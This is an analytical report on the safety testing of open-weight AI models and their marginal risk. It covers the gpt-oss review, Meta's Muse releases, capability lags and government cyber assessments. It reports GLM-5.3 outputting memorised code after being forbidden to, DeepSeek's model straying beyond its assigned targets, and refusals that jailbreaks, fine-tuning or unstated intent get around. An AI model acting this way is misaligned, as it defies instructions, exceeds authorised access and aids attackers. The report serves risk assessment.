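METR has published its own account of the review. It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of an earlier experiment on o4-mini, and it met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make in 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss-120b. After the paper was published, METR checked it to see what had changed.

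Several of the changes were substantial. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and retested every model. It added training on faulty laboratory procedures, separated refusals from real failures, and described its imagined attacker more precisely. It also created TroubleshootingBench in response to the outside reviewers. METR counts eight of its recommendations as adopted and OpenAI counts nine, probably because METR considers one only partly addressed.

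That recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal or explain them, or say how it had registered them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't use the published scores to check OpenAI's conclusion.

On the tacit-knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score that marks the top fifth of individual experts, but none beat 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers. Whether these models are "better than experts" therefore depends on which figure OpenAI uses. METR also noted that o3 had exceeded the expert level on three of four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed. That is reasonable,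 but OpenAI should publish a pass mark for a test that has so much influence on the result.

METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or assess the model's abilities as a whole. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, someone could misuse a version of the model that a biology company had retrained extensively for legitimate work and then published. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that it had to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

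METR's review improved the experiments and revealed a gap in OpenAI's reasoning. METR did not independently find that gpt-oss was safe to publish, and has never claimed to.

### A standard that moves

OpenAI's second question became easier to answer during testing, as other companies released new models. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss therefore no longer looked like an advance, although the model itself was no safer than before.

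Comparing a new model with existing open models makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can already download an equally capable one, though this argument may not always hold. But a series of releases can each pass the test and together add a lot of risk. Suppose every developer publishes only models that score at most three points above the best existing open model. Ten releases could then raise the best score by 30 points without any developer breaking the rule.

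The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Once one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, other developers can point out that their own models add little further risk.

Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up, and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's first question addresses absolute risk, because the High threshold is meant to stay the same whatever other models are available. But it can only prevent the build-up of risk if OpenAI would refuse to publish a High model even when equally capable weights were already public. gpt-oss passed both tests, so its release doesn't show what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. The researchers expect the issue to arise before long, because they think even small open models may reach High if progress continues.

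### Meta's rules for publishing weights

Meta's 2026 models come closer to such a conflict. In April, alongside the first Muse Spark model, Meta published version 2 of its risk rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It sorts models into three levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe before Meta adds any safeguards. A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a scenario such as a small group with moderate skills producing a known biological weapon. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if it is dangerous even to develop, or if it alone makes such a scenario possible in a way that safeguards can't prevent.

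As written, these rules avoid the drift in OpenAI's second question. Meta counts an outcome as a new risk if people couldn't cause it using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A rival's open-weight model is general-purpose AI, so it shouldn't make Meta's threshold easier to pass.

The framework also has rules for open weights. Meta promises to find the upper limit of a model's abilities before release by training it in the dangerous subject, which is essentially malicious fine-tuning. When Meta tests safeguards, it must assume that attackers can continue training the model. It must also update its risk report if it publishes the weights of a model it previously offered only as a service.

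A model rated high before safeguards seems unlikely to meet these rules. As an example of adequate protection, Meta says that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Those thresholds may be useful for a service, but a good BioTIER score is weak evidence of safety for weights that an attacker can download, because OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero with extra training.

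### Muse Spark from April to October

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, unlike its earlier Llama models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was then using it mainly in-house and planned to offer it to selected partners only through a private preview.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as probably "high" before safeguards. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because of three protections: refusals of dangerous questions, systems for detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Only the refusals could be built into downloaded weights, and the reported 98% refusal rate on BioTIER is for the complete service, including any filters around the model, rather than the weights alone.

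Meta also ran tests on the particular obstacles that would stop a real attacker, and compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models that it didn't name. These are the scores for the strongest of the three:

| Obstacles to | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical threats | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Biological threats | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0% | 92.0% |

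So an open-weight model had already matched or beaten Muse Spark on two of the three tests. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, as its rules required, but Muse Spark might have passed under OpenAI's second question.

The rating didn't change in June, when Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covered a new mode of the model and found the existing safeguards adequate. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) repeated the high rating for chemistry and biology and added that Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. The model solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, on its first attempt, up from 65.4%.

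If a model does well on simple challenges like these, Meta's rules require harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic network without triggering alarms. Muse Spark 1.1 solved only 0.5% of one set of long attack scenarios, so the simple challenges seem to have overstated its practical ability. Meta still made the cautious choice to treat the model as high risk and add safeguards.

For the same report, Meta tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had never been trained to refuse, which is roughly what an attacker would get by removing the refusals. Before publishing weights, Meta's rules also require it to find out what an attacker could achieve by also training the model to be better at biology or hacking, which this test doesn't measure.

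### Muse Glimmer

In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that it had distilled from Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, says that the model was too weak to fall under the framework, but that Meta assessed it anyway. Meta tested it in chemistry and biology and inferred the other ratings from the fact that it was weaker than the first Muse Spark. The card mentions no attempt to fine-tune the model for harm.

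Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, partly because larger open-weight models scored higher. This is another argument from comparison, but it supports an absolute rating of "moderate or lower" rather than replacing it. The table lists scores from the Glimmer card and from Meta's reports on Muse Spark.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
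| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology methods | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

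Kimi K3 beats Glimmer on every test, as Meta says. It also beats the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests and isn't far behind on most of the others. K3's weights had been public since July, so anyone could already download a model with roughly the scientific knowledge of one that Meta had rated high. These tests alone don't show that K3 is equally dangerous, because Meta also based its rating on the tests of real obstacles, and it hasn't published K3's results on those.

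### Why did Meta publish Muse Spark Open?

On 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that it is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's services. It therefore descends from a model that Meta had rated, before safeguards, as high in one area and possibly high in another.

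Meta says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Its announcement cites a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and says detailed results are in the model card and a full evaluation report would follow "soon". If the new framework keeps the April rules, Meta had to test a modified version of the model, trained on dangerous subjects, before release. The announcement doesn't mention such tests, so it is unclear whether Meta ran them.

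Whether the evaluation report comes out before or after the model matters more for open weights than for a service. The report on the first Muse Spark is dated 28 April, 20 days after launch, but Meta could still have changed or withdrawn that model if readers had found a serious mistake. Outside experts could examine the full evaluation of Muse Spark Open only after Meta had released the weights and could not take them back.

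Extra safety training is the only change Meta cites to explain why the model was fit to publish, and it isn't a sufficient explanation. It may make casual misuse less likely, but the April rules require protection against people who can retrain the model, which ordinary safety training doesn't provide. Meta may have found a more durable method, removed some of the dangerous knowledge, or tested the model more thoroughly and found it less dangerous than the earlier ratings suggested. The new framework may also have different thresholds. The announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

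The release of Kimi K3 could also have influenced the decision, because it made it easier to argue that Muse Spark Open would add little risk. Meta had just used that argument for Glimmer, although the April rules don't allow it as a reason to lower a high rating. Meta's announcement of its stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, could have mattered too. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) notes that it came three days earlier. Muse Spark was no longer the company's best model, so Meta had less to lose commercially by publishing it, but that didn't make the model less dangerous. The timing fits Alexandr Wang's explanation, reported by TechCentral.ie, that Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for reasons of security and performance.

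Under the April framework, either Wang, as Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release without the agreement of any outside body.

### What other developers test

Google, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai published less than OpenAI did about the testing of their 2025 open-weight models. The table compares what each developer reported. A question mark means unknown, since the developer may have done testing that it didn't report.

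| Model | Tests of dangerous abilities | Tests of modified weights | Outside review | Stated threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | "High"; pass marks unpublished |
| Muse Glimmer | Biology and chemistry; others inferred | None reported | None reported | "Moderate or lower" |
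| Muse Spark Open | Yes, under Meta's newest framework | ? | ? | Met, according to Meta |
| Ergo | Full safety report "upcoming" at launch | ? | ? | ? |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Questions on weapons-related knowledge | None reported | None reported | None given; knowledge called low |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Refusals and jailbreaks only | None reported | None reported | None given |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | None reported at release | None reported | Journal referees, eight months later | None given |
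| GLM-4.5 (2025, Z.ai) | General safety questions only | None reported | None reported | None given |
| Gemma 4, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's 2026 models | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The 2025 rows describe past models, and the same companies may have tested their 2026 models more thoroughly. Google's report on Gemma 3 came closest to a test of dangerous abilities, with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards. These questions measure knowledge, but the gpt-oss tests showed that a model can know a great deal and still be poor at troubleshooting a failed experiment.

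Moonshot used an automated tool to attack Kimi K2 with harmful prompts and compared the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. This helps companies that want to run the model as it is, but it covers only the released version, which is the weakness Wallace and colleagues identified. In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek published a longer safety assessment of the model in *Nature* and warned that further fine-tuning could undo its protections.

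Once weights are public, outsiders can run the missing tests, as Meta did with Gemma 4 and Kimi K3, and as government testers have done with K3. They can also fine-tune the model for harm, which few developers allow on a closed model. Their results can warn people about the model and influence the next release, but they come too late to change the decision to publish this one. For outsiders' findings to affect that decision, the developer has to give them the weights, or let them fine-tune the model, before publication. METR had neither option when it reviewed gpt-oss, so it had to rely on documents, transcripts and OpenAI's answers.

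## How capable are the published models, and what do they refuse?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, took the day a developer published a model's weights and looked back to the first day a closed model had matched or beaten its score:

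lag at release = date of the weights − date a closed model first reached that score

The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model that got there first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
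| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed models for K3.1 Pro and Ergo. The other three are the ones whose release dates fit the lags.

An open model's lag is the time since closed models first reached its score, so it is smallest when the weights are released and grows by a day every day. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index and lagged by 93 days. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and lagged by 177 days.

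The lags in the table show no steady trend, and a single release can change them a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies much the same method to another Artificial Analysis index and puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 and which was only about four months behind by Raschka's count.

### Why the estimates differ

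Different tests can give very different lags for the same model. Two government bodies examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it in several subjects for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested only its hacking ability, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

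| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall ability score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

CAISI's overall score comes from a statistical model that schools also use for exams:

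chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

As in preference training, σ gives a number between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's chance at a task from 50% to about 91%.

The lag CAISI measured may be longer than the index's partly because CAISI also uses private tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap may be wider on PortBench simply because it is harder, but developers can also tune models for public tests, and the answers to those tests can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* also found a larger gap on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks,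 open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Those figures are for an earlier generation of models, so the size of the difference may have changed.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the subject. *Open-weight models*, a page of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

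Epoch AI's general estimate, calculated in May, is lower. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of overall ability. The scores behind this estimate are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, but its uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An average over several releases is therefore much more reliable than the lag of any one model.

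Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months, taken from a composite ranking called AI World, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The range is close to Raschka's, apart from Ergo.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. METR records the length at which each model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model can finish 12-hour tasks, the best open one can finish tasks of about seven hours.

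Mozilla also found that open models double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months. The data cover a short period for such a projection, and Raschka's later figures for Ergo and K3.1 Pro give it little support.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different periods shouldn't all be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. An old test can't separate two recent models that both get nearly everything right, and older models may all score close to zero on a new test. Indexes that link many tests, such as Epoch's, reduce this problem but can't remove it.

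### Who actually gets the best open model?

Most of these estimates describe models running on a hosting company's computers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that people with less hardware are further behind. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model was three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best that fits on a single server was about 10 points below, and the best for a single GPU was about 23 below. A company that downloads weights because it can't send its data to anyone else may therefore be well over four months behind.

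Unreleased models make the true gap larger than the measured one. Raschka counts only closed models the public could use, and notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab finishes a model two months before releasing it, the measured lag is two months too short. Epoch AI has made the same point about its own estimate, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

Open-weight developers also finish their models before publishing them, which partly offsets this. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for 11 days before releasing the weights, and counting from the earlier date would cut the lag from 95 days to 84. But closed labs sometimes hold back their strongest models for much longer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected users, so it doesn't count in a comparison of public models. Correcting for these delays would therefore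 probably widen the gap overall, though nobody outside the labs can say by how much.

### The joint government assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published an assessment that covers only cybersecurity and uses two tests.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to being able to run any program on the target machine. This last milestone, called arbitrary code execution, is the most serious.

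The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
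| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the last milestone | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area, but clearly worse than the leading American models. It completed the full network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

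The Kimi K3 study doesn't name the American models, as Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so the gap is hard to convert into months. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between that report and the K3 study, so the set-ups probably weren't identical. Even so, K3 seems to have been much closer to the closed models of the spring than to the newest ones, which fits the 95-day lag Raschka found for its general ability.

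K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. The institutes had turned off the filters around the American models to measure the most those models could do. The table therefore compares the models' abilities and doesn't show what the American companies' ordinary customers could get the models to do with the filters on.

The results are preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network also has no defenders, its designers deliberately included a path of attack, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says in its own study that a model may stall on such a network because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task, and the step count doesn't show which.

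### GLM-5.3 and later models

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, weeks after the K3 assessment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it at Anthropic (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it produced a complete exploit for ExploitBench's flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview. The leading American models in the July assessment produced complete exploits for about half of the flaws, so GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, but still trailed the best closed models.

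Anthropic competes with Z.ai and objects to open weights, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but other testers broadly agree with it about the model's abilities. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

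The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw comparable progress from a closed model in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By that measure GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind, twice as long as the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests.

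Irregular also checked how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot what had changed. The test didn't forbid this, and closed models do it too. But when Irregular did forbid GLM-5.3 to output memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. High scores on tests built from public software may overstate how well a model would do on a program it has never seen, and cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using code it has memorised.

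The Israeli firm A Security avoided this problem by testing models on web applications created for the purpose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per flaw found, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

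These results don't show that open models have overtaken closed ones. None of the closed models tested came from Anthropic, and A Security's software divided the work into 100 leads, so a model could skip much of the long-range planning that the government network requires. DeepSeek's model also strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others, on at least 4.5% of leads. This is a problem for a company testing its own systems, though perhaps not for an attacker, because the model could touch machines it has no permission to attack.

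For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed hacking-related material from the pretraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed about twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. Filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability but didn't stop it, as one would expect if that ability comes largely from general programming skill. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

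Independent safety tests of the American models are harder to find than tests of the GLM and Kimi models. Ergo had been public for only two days when Raschka measured its lag, and Muse Spark Open for seven weeks. Both scored well enough on general benchmarks to warrant similar safety testing.

### What does GLM-5.2 refuse?

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, and the model refused none of them. SaferAI also estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. The Next Web reports both findings in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

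CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, it never refused, even though the tasks could run to 300 messages.

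The two evaluations probably got different results because their tasks were worded differently. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when the user openly states a bad intention and to help with the same kind of work when the user doesn't. People with bad intentions can leave them out, so the model's refusals offer less protection than the high refusal rate on the 30 requests suggests. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like the ExploitBench tasks than the openly malicious requests.

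GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. The scores therefore don't measure how useful the answers would be to someone trying to cause harm.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, mostly those that involved working out what a compiled program does. Its refusals were inconsistent, so repeating the task was enough to get a result.

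None of these results includes a false refusal rate, so they don't show how well Z.ai balanced safety against usefulness. Security staff and biologists have legitimate reasons to make many of the same requests as the testers.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email, document or calendar entry for an agent to read and obey. None of 31 published attacks worked on it. It also resisted attacks that CAISI's software refined by trial and error for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. This protection benefits the user, so people who run a model have no reason to remove it, and it is more likely to remain in practice than refusals that get in the user's way.

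### Hosted services and downloaded weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers with nothing added, as a self-hosting user might. For the refusal tests, it used the American models through their companies' services with all the usual filters on. This is a fair comparison of what the public gets, but some of the American refusals may have come from filters, so it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than OpenAI or Anthropic trained theirs. The same caution applies to Anthropic's study, in which simple techniques usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards but never succeeded against Claude models with their protections in place.

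For the ability tests, CAISI had the American models' filters switched off, but every model kept its trained refusals. GLM-5.2's scores are therefore for the released weights, not a version modified to comply with every request. CAISI regards its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

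CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service and warns that it could behave differently, especially on safeguards. The K3 assessment has the opposite limitation, because it came out before anyone could download the weights. Refusals may also differ between companies that host the same model, since one might screen requests about hacking or biology while another passes everything through.

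## Do public weights raise or lower the risk to society?

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened anyway. A model that helps with hacking and never refuses may add no new danger if attackers already have tools that work as well. The researchers who popularised the term explained to a reader of the blog AI as Normal Technology that "marginal" means "compared with the alternatives", not "small". Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

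### How to estimate marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step method for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst names a threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences society already has. The analyst then estimates the risk that open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one completed them all. The other six hadn't shown that open models increase the risk, though their conclusions may still be correct.

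Some of the 25 authors worked for Hugging Face, Meta and GitHub, which benefit from openness, but their method doesn't always produce results in its favour. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done serious harm this way. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. However, they wrote that in February 2024, when open models were far worse at programming than they are now.

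### A cyberattack by a moderately skilled group

Suppose a few people with a year or two of experience want to break into medium-sized companies, steal data and demand payment. How much more damage would they do if someone published the weights of a model that is good at hacking?

Society already faces substantial risk without public weights. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on a server he was using for the attacks. His instructions were often vague, and the models supplied much of the technical skill he lacked. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine, but none of the flags stopped him.

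Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. Better models are available to anyone who can pay for the hardware. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks at every level of difficulty, from those for technically minded beginners to those for specialists with more than ten years' experience. The group in this example could therefore get help with work well beyond its own skill.

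Price makes little difference to a ransomware group choosing between open and closed models. AISI estimates that, at the developers' own rates, one long attempt on its simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, which gets about as far. The $39 saving is trivial next to a large ransom. The group gains more from the secrecy of an open model, because no company can read its requests, close its account or give its records to the police. How much this secrecy helps depends on how well closed developers guard their own models. In the case Uren describes, their monitoring achieved almost nothing, so an open model would have added little. An equally capable open model helps attackers more as closed developers improve their filters.

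The remaining step is to account for defences. Companies can require a second proof of identity at login, divide their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything, and keep backups offline. Defenders can also use the new model. Kapoor and colleagues expected automated tools to favour defenders, because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But that assumes defenders will invest in the tools and fix the flaws they find. A fix can also help attackers find the flaw, as when GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had updated.

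A simple model shows how much depends on this last step:

break-ins = attempts × chance of success

The figures in the table are invented. In this example, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year without the open model and 80 with it. They make more attempts with the open model because nobody can close their accounts.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Break-ins | Marginal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
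| No release | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | – |
| Release, same defences | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | +60 |
| Release, somewhat better defences | 8,000 | 1.5% | 120 | +20 |
| Release, much better defences | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | −20 |

The release does no net harm if it leads defenders to cut an attack's chance of success to 1.25% or less. Nobody has good real-world figures for any of these columns. Publishing a strong hacking model probably adds some risk from a group like this one at first, because the group can use it the same day, while most companies take weeks or months to improve their defences.

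### Small additions that sum to a large one

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which the gpt-oss release raised, is that each release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water slowly coming to a boil.

The added risk attributed to a model's release depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two. A pre-AI baseline assumes a fixed level of technology, such as that of 2023, so the measured risk grows as models improve. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released. OpenAI used a post-AI baseline when it compared gpt-oss with other open models, while Meta's rules of April 2026 use something close to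 a pre-AI one. The paper also found that developers often don't make clear which baseline they mean.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether matching a dangerous rival even once is harmless. The paper is about companies that weaken safeguards because a competitor has, but its reasoning also applies to publishing weights. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because two models often have different strengths.

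The argument doesn't apply to accidents. If a model sometimes gives a harmful reply to a suicidal user, a second model with the same fault does more harm as more people use it, however much harm the first one does. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

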